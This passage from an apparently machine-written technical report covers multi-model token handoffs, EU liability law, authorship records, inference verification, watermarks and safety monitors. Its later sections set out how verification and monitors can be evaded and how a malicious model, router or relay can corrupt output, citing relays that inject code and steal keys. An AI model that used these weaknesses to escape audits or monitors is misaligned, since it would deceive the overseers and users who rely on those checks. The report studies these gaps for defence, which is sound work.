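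An argument from unpredictability leads to the same conclusion. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a machine behaves in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) recounts. An operator who lets a small model write most of the text to save money can foresee that it will sometimes write a word that matters, even though nobody could have predicted this particular reply.

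### When each part comes from a different firm

The argument is stronger when several firms are involved. Suppose one firm makes the small model, another the large model, and a third the router, and a fourth combines them into a medicine service. After the patient falls ill, the firms may each give a true defense. The small model's maker says it never recommended the model for medical advice. The large model's maker shows that its model would have written "not". The router's maker says the service company set the threshold, and the service company says it relied on the others' test results.

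Knowing which model wrote "take" matters more when each model belongs to a different company. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between a salad, whose ingredients are easy to pick out, and a blended soup, where it may be unclear whether one ingredient or the combination tastes off. Routing with a log is close to the salad. The blend in which both models preferred a safe word is like the soup, because neither company's model would have given the dangerous advice on its own.

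Neumann and Singh add that each firm can usually see and control only the parts it manages. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus's interviews with engineers, which suggest that people take responsibility only for components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the result "accountability fragmentation" and proposes dividing responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

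On those criteria, the service company has the largest share of the responsibility. It controlled the threshold, knew that patients would use the service, and was the only firm that could easily have tested the combination. The small model's maker would have a larger share if it had known of a weakness on drug questions and not disclosed it.

Fine-grained mixing usually requires someone to take on this role. The router in the earlier examples needs the models' probabilities or internal state at every step, so somebody has to connect the models and keep them running together. But two agents from different companies can exchange a task over the internet even if nobody chose to pair them. If a travel assistant and an airline's agent misunderstand each other, there may be no company that designed the combination or could have tested it. When separate firms are involved, the risk that nobody is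 accountable may therefore be greater when models hand off whole tasks than when they hand off tokens.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of each company

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use, in the wording quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A company that builds a system on a model is a downstream provider, whether the model is its own or another firm's, according to the definitions listed by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

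| In the medicine example | Role | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the two models, if these are general-purpose models | Model provider | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it |
| Service company | System provider | If the system is high-risk, meet the Act's safety requirements |
| Router's maker | Component supplier | If the system is high-risk, agree in writing on the information and access it will give the system provider |
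| A clinic that uses the service | Deployer | If the system is high-risk, follow the provider's instructions |

Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, makers of open models need not supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A routed pair often contains an open model, so the service company may get less information about that model.

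Article 25 sets out the duties along the value chain, which apply only to high-risk systems. A medicine service might qualify if it counts as a medical device, but a general chatbot that happens to answer a question about alcohol probably wouldn't. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the clinic would become the provider of a high-risk system if it put its own name on the system or substantially modified it. The original provider would then no longer count as that system's provider, but would have to share its documentation, known failure modes and technical access. It would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the principle as accountability following control.

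Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its models, tools and components. This requirement would cover the makers of both models and the router, but not the maker of a router that is publicly available under a free and open-source licence.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation also specified what the original provider must share and added fines for firms that don't cooperate or don't make the written agreements.

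The Act is mostly about preventing harm, and Article 25 doesn't give an injured patient compensation.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation and explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. The German parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

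Under the directive, the patient could claim against the service company without proving that it was careless. The company is liable for a defective product and for any defective component it built in. If a defective model made the service defective, the model's maker is liable too. When several firms are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. So the patient doesn't need to know which model wrote "take", and responsibility under this law doesn't require an identified contributor.

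The patient still has to prove that the service was defective, that the harm occurred and that the defect caused it. Courts have not yet settled when one wrong word in a chatbot's answer makes the software defective. Under the directive, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, and the company can try to disprove it. An answer whose tokens can't be traced to the models that produced them is a good example of such complexity, so hiding the models' roles could weaken the company's defence.

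A component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions. In the blend where both models preferred a safe word, the models' makers could argue that the averaging rule was at fault, which would leave the service company to pay.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data not used for professional purposes. The traveller who missed a wedding in Oslo would have to rely on other law, such as contract law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left in assigning responsibility along the value chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back.

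### Whether granularity changes the legal answer

Under both laws, duties depend on who put their name on the product, who controls it, what it is for and how risky it is. The same rules apply whether a service switches models at every token or once a day.

The handoff design can affect responsibility indirectly by changing the level of risk. Suppose the service company replaces exact verification with a relaxed rule, and jailbreaks succeed more than twice as often, as in the tests described earlier. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or an update under their control, so the company would remain liable. If another firm made the change without the company's consent and then offered the altered service, that firm could count as the manufacturer, provided the change was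 substantial.

Once a company has paid the patient, it may try to recover money from the other liable firms under national law, and authorship and causation then matter again. If a small software firm supplied the component, the two companies may have agreed in advance to rule this out. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) predicts that disputes over chains of firms and modifications will make lawsuits longer and more expensive. Fine-grained mixing is likely to add to that cost, because the firms may have to argue over a single word and the probabilities that two models gave it.

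## Auditing a mixed output

When two firms dispute whose model wrote a word, an auditor can check the authorship record, if the operator kept one, or try to infer authorship from the text. A record takes very little space. Inference can work without the operator's help, but it needs far longer passages than most token-level handoffs produce.

### What a record has to contain

Recording which of two models wrote each token takes at most one bit per token. A 300-token reply needs at most 300 bits, or 38 bytes, while its text takes roughly 1,200 bytes. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day would need up to 125 gigabytes a day for the record, which fits on a cheap memory card.

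The record shrinks further if one model writes most of the text. If the large model writes each token with a probability of 5%, the average information per token is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits,

or about 11 bytes for the whole reply. A reply with a single switch needs only the position of the switch, which takes 9 bits. Storage is therefore a poor excuse for keeping no record.

Replaying the output, to see why a model chose a word or whether the record is true, takes much more data:

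| Handoff | Who wrote what | Also needed for a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Token routing | One bit per token | Versions of both models and the router, threshold, sampling settings, random seeds |
| Blending | Weights, and each model's probabilities for the likeliest tokens | Versions of both models, sampling settings, random seed |
| Drafting and checking | Whether the system accepted, replaced or added each token | Versions of both models, acceptance rule, sampling settings, random seeds |
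| Reply, or part of one | Model names and the position of any switch | The prefix that each model received, model versions, sampling settings, random seeds |
| Task | Agent and model for each step | Task description and full transcript, with the result of every tool |

Blending requires the most storage. Saving the ten most likely tokens from each of two models, at 6 bytes per entry, takes 120 bytes per generated token, almost a thousand times as much as the single bit.

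### What telemetry standards and the AI Act ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, so that different monitoring tools can use the same data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define one record for each call to a model. Traceloop, whose software produces such records, defines one field for the model requested and another for the model used. Comparing the two would reveal a switch like the one in Codex. Other fields that OpenTelemetry lists, such as the temperature and whether the reply was streamed, also describe the whole request.

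These fields describe only the request as a whole, so they can't show that Fable and Opus each wrote part of the help-desk reply. Anthropic's usage record and fallback marker are more informative.

The standard suits delegated tasks better, because each subagent makes its own calls and leaves its own records. It also allows for calls to models inside the same program, so the operator of a token router could log every internal call, but it would take hundreds of separate records to store a few hundred bits.

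The provider named in these records may differ from the real one, since many services can be reached through OpenAI's interface, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The conventions are also unfinished and had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. It doesn't specify whether a medicine service's logs must record which model produced each reply, let alone each token. A company could argue that one entry per request is enough, and a regulator could answer that a router's choices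 affect safety and belong in the log.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. A company that keeps logs for only the minimum period could therefore delete the evidence before anyone sues. The logging duties start on the same postponed dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

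### Checking whether the record is true

The operator writes its own record, so an auditor may want to test it. Inference verification means confirming that a particular model, running correctly, produced a particular text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) develops it to catch a hacked server that smuggles out a model's parameters inside ordinary replies. The same method could also test whether the operator's record names the right model.

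The method relies on the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain that vLLM and most other modern serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. At temperature 1, the total for token i is

ln P(i) + gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the noise. Anyone with the seed can recompute the noise exactly.

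Suppose that after "Do" the noise is 0.5 for "take" and 0.3 for "not". With the probabilities from the medicine example, the totals are:

| | take | not | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (0.7 and 0.3) | 0.14 | −0.90 | take |
| Large model (0.4 and 0.6) | −0.42 | −0.21 | not |

If the reply contains "take" and the record lists the large model as its source, the replay contradicts the record, because the large model's total for "take" is about 0.2 below its total for "not". Karvonen and colleagues use this gap to measure how far a token departs from what the claimed model should have written.

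One mismatch proves little, because rounding causes some mismatches even when everyone is honest. In *MarginGate*'s (2026) tests, processing a request alongside others changed between 0.3% and 0.6% of tokens. At 0.4%, if the changes are independent, only about 30% of 300-token replies (0.996³⁰⁰) would be identical when regenerated. The verifier therefore runs the model once over the saved text instead of regenerating it, and checks each token given the saved tokens before it. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens then matched exactly, and they average the gaps over many tokens to detect a real difference.

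The tests covered three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. About 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had compressed the model's parameters to 4 bits each. Detecting a subtler change, to the number format of the KV cache, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The test closest to token-level handoff simulated a fault. For 1% of tokens, the software picked at random from the model's 2 or 32 most likely tokens instead of using the model's probabilities. The method detected both versions with a Llama model. With the largest model, averaging the gaps failed to detect the two-token version when the fault-free comparison runs came from a mixture of hardware. Counting only the most extreme gaps detected it using 10,000 tokens, or about 33 replies of 300 tokens. This can show that a service has a fault, but not which words in a given reply the fault produced.

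None of these tests involved a second model. Karvonen and colleagues sketch, but haven't tested, an extension to speculative decoding in which the operator logs whether each token was accepted, replaced or added at the end of a round, and the verifier runs both models over the text. Token routing should allow a similar check, with the verifier replaying each token under the model named in the record. A false entry for one token could still be mistaken for rounding error, especially if both models gave that token a fairly high probability.

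The verifier needs the models' parameters, so outsiders can't check a closed model without the owner's help. The verifier also needs the seed, except at temperature zero, where the correct token is the most likely one. But a provider could behave honestly at temperature zero and cheat on ordinary requests.

An operator can also save a fingerprint, a compressed copy of a model's internal calculations for some of the tokens. A fingerprint of two tokens was enough to detect the 4-bit compression. But as Rinberg and colleagues point out, existing fingerprints show only that a text is consistent with a model's calculations, not that the model generated it. If a small model wrote the entire reply and the large model read it once, the fingerprint would match the large model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save the provider nothing, because it would still have to run the large model.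 Yet they mention that a model often reads a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one, so the provider could still save money by cheating.

Verification can find faults that don't appear in a correct authorship record. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. An authorship record would still have listed the right model for each of those tokens.

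### Why attribution takes about 46 tokens

Without a record, an auditor has to compare how likely each model was to write the text. Call the two candidates A and B. Each token contributes evidence equal to

ln [P_A(token | prefix) / P_B(token | prefix)].

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. If A is the large model and B the small one, "not" after "Do" contributes ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 nats, or odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the large model. "Take" would give odds of 1.75 to 1 in favour of the small one.

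The contributions add up because the probabilities multiply. If A wrote the passage and the average contribution is 0.1 nats, then n tokens give 0.1n nats on average. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100 = 4.6 nats, so

n = ln 100 / 0.1 ≈ 46 tokens,

or about 35 English words. The figure of 0.1 is an illustration, since the real average depends on the models and the subject. Two versions of one model may differ by much less.

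The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The auditor knows both models and can compute their probabilities with the original settings and the full prefix, including any hidden instructions.
- A single model wrote the whole passage, and the auditor knows where it begins and ends.
- Both models were equally likely to have written it before anyone looked at the text. If A writes only 5% of such passages, evidence of 100 to 1 leaves odds of about 5 to 1.
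- The passage provides the average amount of evidence.

The last assumption fails about half the time. If the total evidence is roughly normally distributed, its variance is twice its mean, because a likelihood ratio must average 1 under the rival model. After 46 tokens, the evidence averages 4.6 nats with a standard deviation of about 3. The auditor needs about 130 tokens for a 95% chance of reaching 100 to 1.

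Most token-level handoffs are far shorter than that. At 0.1 nats per token, one token gives odds of 1.1 to 1, and a five-token phrase gives 1.6 to 1. Routers tend to switch where the models disagree, so those tokens may provide more evidence than average, but "not" still gave odds of only 2 to 1. A single token is decisive only if one model gave it almost no probability. Under exact verification, the text contains no evidence of the draft model, because using one doesn't change the probability of any text.

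Finding an unmarked switch is harder than attributing a known passage. In the help-desk reply, an auditor with both models' parameters could tell that Fable wrote the beginning and Opus the end, because 120 and 180 tokens provide about 12 and 18 nats of evidence. But moving the supposed boundary by ten tokens changes the evidence by only about 1 nat, so the auditor can rule out a boundary at odds of 100 to 1 only if it is at least about 46 tokens from the true one. Anthropic's marker gives the exact position. A reply with 30 handoffs of one token each has no passage long enough for the auditor to attribute. Programs that divide a document among several human authors usually work with whole sentences or paragraphs for a similar reason.

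### Catching a substituted model from outside

An auditor with no access to a service's records can at least test whether it uses the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a service's replies follow the promised model's probabilities. Under this definition, the test must produce few false accusations and work even if the provider tries to evade detection.

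Avoiding false accusations is difficult because honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, hidden instructions and penalties for repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by separating changes that affect every reply from changes that affect only some. Their test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects one reply to each.
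2. A local copy of the advertised model scores each reply. The score measures how much more surprising the reply's tokens are than the model would expect, in standard deviations.
3. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. This absorbs most shifts that affect all the replies together.
4. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3, and compares the count with a limit set by running the model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

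Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 ordinary services that offer one of two open models, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They then replaced 10% of the replies with replies from a cheaper model. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. Two earlier methods, held to the same limit on false alarms, never detected it in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared them. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

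The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long replies, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the replies. The Codex fallback from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 was a switch of this kind, and outsiders couldn't have run the test without OpenAI's parameters.

Mei and colleagues substituted whole replies and did not test mixing within a reply. Their method would probably work poorly on such mixed replies. If a second model writes a tenth of the tokens in every reply, all the scores shift slightly and together, and step 3 removes much of that shift.

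A rough calculation shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. At each token, the mixed distribution differs from the advertised model's by only a tenth as much as the second model's does. For small differences, evidence grows with the square of the difference, so 0.1 nats per token falls to

0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 nats.

When the models switch between tokens, an auditor then needs about 4,600 tokens to reach a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 (4.6 nats of evidence), even if the auditor knows the second model and its share of the text. When the second model writes whole replies, a single 300-token reply provides about 30 nats. Switching between tokens therefore makes a second model much harder to detect than switching between replies, even if it writes the same share of the text.

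These tests also depend on sending new requests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, a 2026 paper, points out that outside auditors typically work after the event, with no control over the prompts, the sampling or the logs. The patient's lawyer, for example, has only one reply, and collecting 200 new replies can't show which model wrote the original.

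### Watermarks in shared text

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text so that a program can recognise the text later. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, then makes green tokens somewhat likelier. Ordinary text is about 50% green, so someone with the key can count the green tokens and check whether there are more than chance would explain.

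Suppose a marked model writes 75% green tokens. In n tokens of ordinary text, the expected number of green ones is n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If the marked model writes a share f of the text and an unmarked model the rest, the excess in standard deviations is

z = 0.25fn / (√n/2) = 0.5f√n.

A cautious detector might require z = 4, which takes n = 64/f² tokens:

| Share written by the marked model | Tokens needed |
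|---|---|
| 100% | 64 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 50% | 256 |
| 5% | 25,600 |

Handoffs dilute the pattern but don't break it, because the detector needs only the previous token, not which model wrote it. If a small model writes 95% of a reply and a large model writes the rest, the small model's mark would remain easy to find, but the large model's would be undetectable in any one reply. The formula assumes that every token is equally easy to mark. In practice, a token that the model is nearly certain of leaves little room for a mark. Routers tend to give the large model the uncertain tokens, so its mark may be somewhat stronger than its share suggests.

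A positive result shows that the marked model took part, but it doesn't show which words that model wrote. If the small model in the medicine example has the mark, a long answer will test positive, and the result won't show that the large model supplied "not".

The design of the handoff determines which model's watermark survives. Blending a watermarked and an unwatermarked model equally has the same effect as f = 50%. Under exact verification, a watermark in the draft model alone disappears, because the output follows the target model's probabilities. A watermark in the target model survives in full, though the system may reject more drafted tokens because the draft model doesn't favour the green ones. A relaxed verification rule preserves some of the draft model's watermark.

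### Monitors that judge the text, whoever wrote it

An overseer can sometimes stop harmful text without knowing which model wrote it, because a monitor can judge the combined output as one text. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sorts monitoring tools by whether they decide before, during or after the reply. A monitor that waits for the finished reply has the full context, but the service must either delay the reply or let the user read it before it is checked.

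Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built the Streaming Content Monitor, which reads a reply token by token and stops it once a set number of tokens look harmful. They trained it on about 23,000 of the 29,000 prompt-reply pairs they collected. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and the team then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. During training, the monitor also learned to judge whole replies, which helped it recognise early signs of harm.

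They compared it with ordinary monitors of the same size. The scores below are F1 scores. Missed harm and false alarms both lower the score, and a monitor that makes neither error scores 100.

| Size of monitor (parameters) | Ordinary monitor, finished reply | Ordinary monitor, partial reply | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
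| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

Ordinary monitors do badly on unfinished text because they were trained on complete replies. The largest of them wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless replies. The Streaming Content Monitor did about as well as a monitor that reads the whole reply, or better, and needed on average only the first 18% of a harmful reply. Its operator can choose how many harmful tokens it must detect before it flags a reply. Raising that number from one to ten reduced false alarms but lowered the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%.

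A successor, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful an unfinished reply is likely to become. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no dangerous instructions yet, but most continuations would. To create training data, they had four models each write four continuations of each unfinished reply, then averaged a safety model's ratings of the results.

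On 813 harmful replies, the largest StreamGuard model stepped in by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, stepped in later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. An earlier streaming monitor of the same size missed 7.9%. Across six other test sets, the best monitor that read the finished reply still did slightly better than StreamGuard, with an average F1 score of 83.6 compared with 81.9. Both scores are much lower than those of the Streaming Content Monitor, which Li, Sheng and colleagues tested on replies labelled in the same way as its training data.

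*SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which a monitor checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next one, and the user is shown only sentences that have passed. This suits token-level handoff because the monitor checks "Do not take this with alcohol" as a whole, however many models wrote it.

A monitor on the combined output reads what the user reads, so it works the same way whether one model or several wrote the reply. But neither Li, Sheng and colleagues nor Kavumba and colleagues report testing their monitors on replies that change models partway. These monitors look for harmful content such as instructions for violence, so they could easily miss a calmly worded error about a medicine. When a monitor does stop a reply, the operator still needs a record of which model wrote each part to know which one to fix.

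### Monitors attached to one model

Some monitors read a model's internal calculations instead of its text, and operators have good reasons to prefer them. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attached one with about 16 million parameters to models with 7 to 8 billion. At each token, the monitor selects four of the model's layers to examine. It added 12% to the time per reply in the paper's main speed test. On four of five test sets, it detected harm during the reply better than separate monitors with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

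But Wei and colleagues had to train a separate monitor for each model, and each monitor can check only text that its model processes. Their models processed replies from existing collections rather than writing their own, so a monitor can check another model's text if its own model processes that text in time. Under token routing, the small model usually processes the large model's tokens when control returns to it, and the user may have seen them by then. After the fallback in the help-desk example, a monitor attached to Fable would cover Fable's 120 tokens and none of the 180 from Opus. An orchestrator's monitor covers a subagent's final message but not the searches behind it.

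Monitoring only one model's words would be worse. In the medicine example, the small model wrote "Do take this with alcohol" and the large model wrote "not". A monitor that checked only the small model's words might stop a safe answer, and one that checked only the large model's would have nothing to judge.

A forecast of harm also depends on which model writes next. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety of an unfinished reply as the probability that it ends safely if a particular model continues it. Suppose a reply to a dangerous request begins with "Sure", and the current model would nearly always go on to refuse. The forecast for that model would rate the reply as probably safe, but it no longer applies if the router passes the next sentence to a model that tends to comply. StreamGuard is less affected because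 its training used continuations by four models, though a router could still choose a model that behaves unlike any of them.

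## How an untrustworthy component can exploit a handoff

Records and monitors are mostly designed for accidental errors. If someone has tampered with part of a system, the harm depends on how much of the output that part writes and whether it gets control at important points.

### Where the trouble can start

The untrustworthy component may be a model, such as an open model that somebody has retrained to give wrong answers. It may also be the router, or a relay, which is a service that passes customers' requests to the companies that run the models. Even if every component works as designed, an outsider may supply text that misleads them.

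| Source of the trouble | What it can change | When it has control | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The parts it writes, and through them what later models write | When the router picks it | The operator, with an authorship record |
| The router | Which model writes each part, and possibly the record of that choice | At every possible handoff | An auditor who replays its decisions |
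| A relay | Any request and any reply | On every request | A customer who compares it with the official service |
| An outsider | The text that the router and the models read | When a prompt, file or search result brings that text in | The operator, by checking inputs and actions |

A router that only chooses between models can't write any text itself. In the medicine example, it could only give the second word to whichever model is more likely to write "take". A relay, however, can insert any word. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relay ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider, so it holds the whole exchange in readable form. Several papers call relays "API routers", although they don't have to choose between models.

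### One percent of tokens or one percent of replies

Suppose a service includes one untrustworthy model, and every reply has 100 tokens. Depending on the design, the router picks that model at random for either 1% of tokens or 1% of whole replies.

Under token-level switching, the chance that the model writes none of a reply is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It therefore writes at least one token in

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

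of replies. Under reply-level switching, it writes nothing in 99% of replies and everything in the other 1%. The amount of text is the same, as a count over 10,000 replies shows:

| | 1% of tokens | 1% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the untrustworthy model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Replies that contain any of them | 6,340 | 100 |
| Average number in each of those replies | 1.6 | 100 |

The 63% limits how much the untrustworthy model can change the distribution of replies. As in the side-by-side comparison of exact and relaxed verification, the service writes the same text as a fully trustworthy copy unless the router picks the untrustworthy model at least once. So no event, such as a patient getting dangerous advice, can become more than 63 percentage points more likely. For reply-level switching, the limit is 1 percentage point.

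*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) applies the same reasoning to a learning program that lets an expert take some of its steps. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) describes a common shortcut, which replaces 1 − (1 − β)ᵀ with the larger βT, where β is the chance of a switch at each step and T is the number of steps. Here βT is 100%, which rules nothing out, so this case requires the exact formula.

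A limit on change is not a measure of harm, because most tokens hardly matter. Suppose that m of the 100 positions are critical, meaning that a bad token there ruins the reply, and that a bad token anywhere else does nothing. The untrustworthy model then gets at least one critical position in 1 − 0.99ᵐ of replies:

| Critical positions in a reply | Replies at risk, 1% of tokens | Replies at risk, 1% of replies |
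|---|---|---|
| None (harm takes a long passage) | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

The two designs are equally risky when only one word is critical, like "not" in the medicine example. Token-level switching is riskier when many words are critical, as in a long calculation where any wrong digit spoils the result. Reply-level switching is riskier when the harm requires a long coherent passage, such as a persuasive false news story, which can't be produced by inserting scattered single tokens.

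The table leaves out the damage a bad token elsewhere can do when later text builds on it. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for a simple case in which each output depends on the one before. By this formula, a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time after a correct history makes about 29 mistakes in 100 outputs, rather than one, when it continues from its own outputs. Language models often recover from an odd word, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

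The comparison also depends on whether one counts replies or whole conversations. By the same formula, reply-level switching gives the untrustworthy model at least one reply in 63% of 100-reply conversations.

### When the router doesn't choose at random

Routers usually choose a model for a reason, not at random. Many token-level methods call the large model where the small one is uncertain, often at the words that decide the answer. If an untrustworthy large model always writes the one critical word in a 100-word reply, it writes only 1% of the text but could corrupt every reply.

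The same concentration can happen with whole replies. A medical model might write 1% of a service's replies but all of its replies about medicines. An operator who reports only the average share would badly mislead patients about their risk.

An operator can also use non-random selection for protection. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the sensitivity to jailbreaks lies in the opening of a reply, so the risk falls if the router never lets the untrustworthy model write the opening, even if that model's share stays at 1%.

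In some designs, a model's own output affects how long it keeps control. R-Stitch, for example, lets the small model keep writing as long as its probabilities indicate confidence. The 1% then describes what the model has done but doesn't limit what it will do next. An operator can restore a limit by counting tokens in separate code that the model can't influence. But a cap of one token per reply wouldn't protect the patient if the model could choose which token.

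### When an exact check follows

Exact verification reduces the 63% to zero for an untrustworthy draft model. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (2024) defines a verification rule as valid only if it works for every pair of draft and target models, including pairs with a hostile draft model. This protection fails if the system relies on false probabilities from the draft model, as explained earlier, and it doesn't cover an untrustworthy target model. Relaxed verification gives up part of the protection against the draft model.

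Even with exact verification, an attacker can slow the system, either with altered prompts like those in *Mistletoe* or with a hostile draft model that proposes useless tokens. In the worst case, each round produces only one token. With the Chinchilla timings given earlier, that token would take 21.3 milliseconds, about 50% longer than the 14.1 milliseconds Chinchilla needs alone. Exact verification still protects the content of the reply, and the operator can limit the slowdown by turning drafting off when the acceptance rate drops.

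### One malicious model in a group of six

*Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured what an untrustworthy member does to a group of models. The researchers started with five specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added a malicious sixth. They made it malicious in four ways: by instructing it, altering its internal calculations, training it on wrong answers, and rewarding it for bad ones. They ran ten sets of tests on safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

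| How the models work together | Largest fall in average score |
|---|---|
| A language model picks one model for each reply | 21.7% |
| A second type of router picks one model for each reply | 35.0% |
| Models debate and revise their answers | 4.8% |
| Models give each other feedback | 7.1% |
| The system averages the models' scores for each token | None |

Part of the gap comes from differences in what was tested. Altering the model's internal calculations did the most damage under routing, but Yang and colleagues didn't try it with token-level averaging. They did test the model trained with reversed rewards in every arrangement, and it lowered scores by an average of 12.3% under routing but didn't lower them under token-level averaging.

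The routers don't seem to have chosen the malicious model at random. On a test of whether models decline requests they shouldn't fulfil, the second router's score fell from 0.613 to 0.168. If the router had picked the malicious model at random, for one reply in six, and that model had failed every time, the score would have been about 0.51, so the router probably picked it far more often.

Averaging protected the group because each model had only a small say. The theoretical limit gives no hint of this. If a system averages six models' probabilities equally, one member can shift any event by up to a sixth at a single token, and over 100 tokens the limit rises to almost 100%. The measured harm was nil, which is a good reason not to read such limits as forecasts. (Yang and colleagues averaged raw scores, which works more like multiplying probabilities and lacks even the limit of a sixth.)

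A different blending formula was much less robust. A version of contrastive decoding, applied to the best and worst models in the group, fell from 56.5% to 22.0% on school mathematics when the group included the model trained with reversed rewards. So the weight a formula gives each model matters at least as much as the granularity.

### Relays that change what they carry

Relays are popular because they offer many models through one account, often at a discount. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free relays. Nine inserted malicious code into replies, and two of the relays used triggers designed to avoid notice. Seventeen touched login details the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key had passed through it.

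An honest relay can become dangerous if someone tampers with its software. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used program for running relays, that collected passwords and wallet keys. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions the incident and measures what a hostile relay can do to four programming agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers prepared 400 harmful alterations of four types, from crude replacements to edits that came with a matching explanation. Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any of the four types. Lists of permitted commands and review by a separate model gave only partial protection. Such safeguards assume that the reply the agent receives is the one the provider sent.

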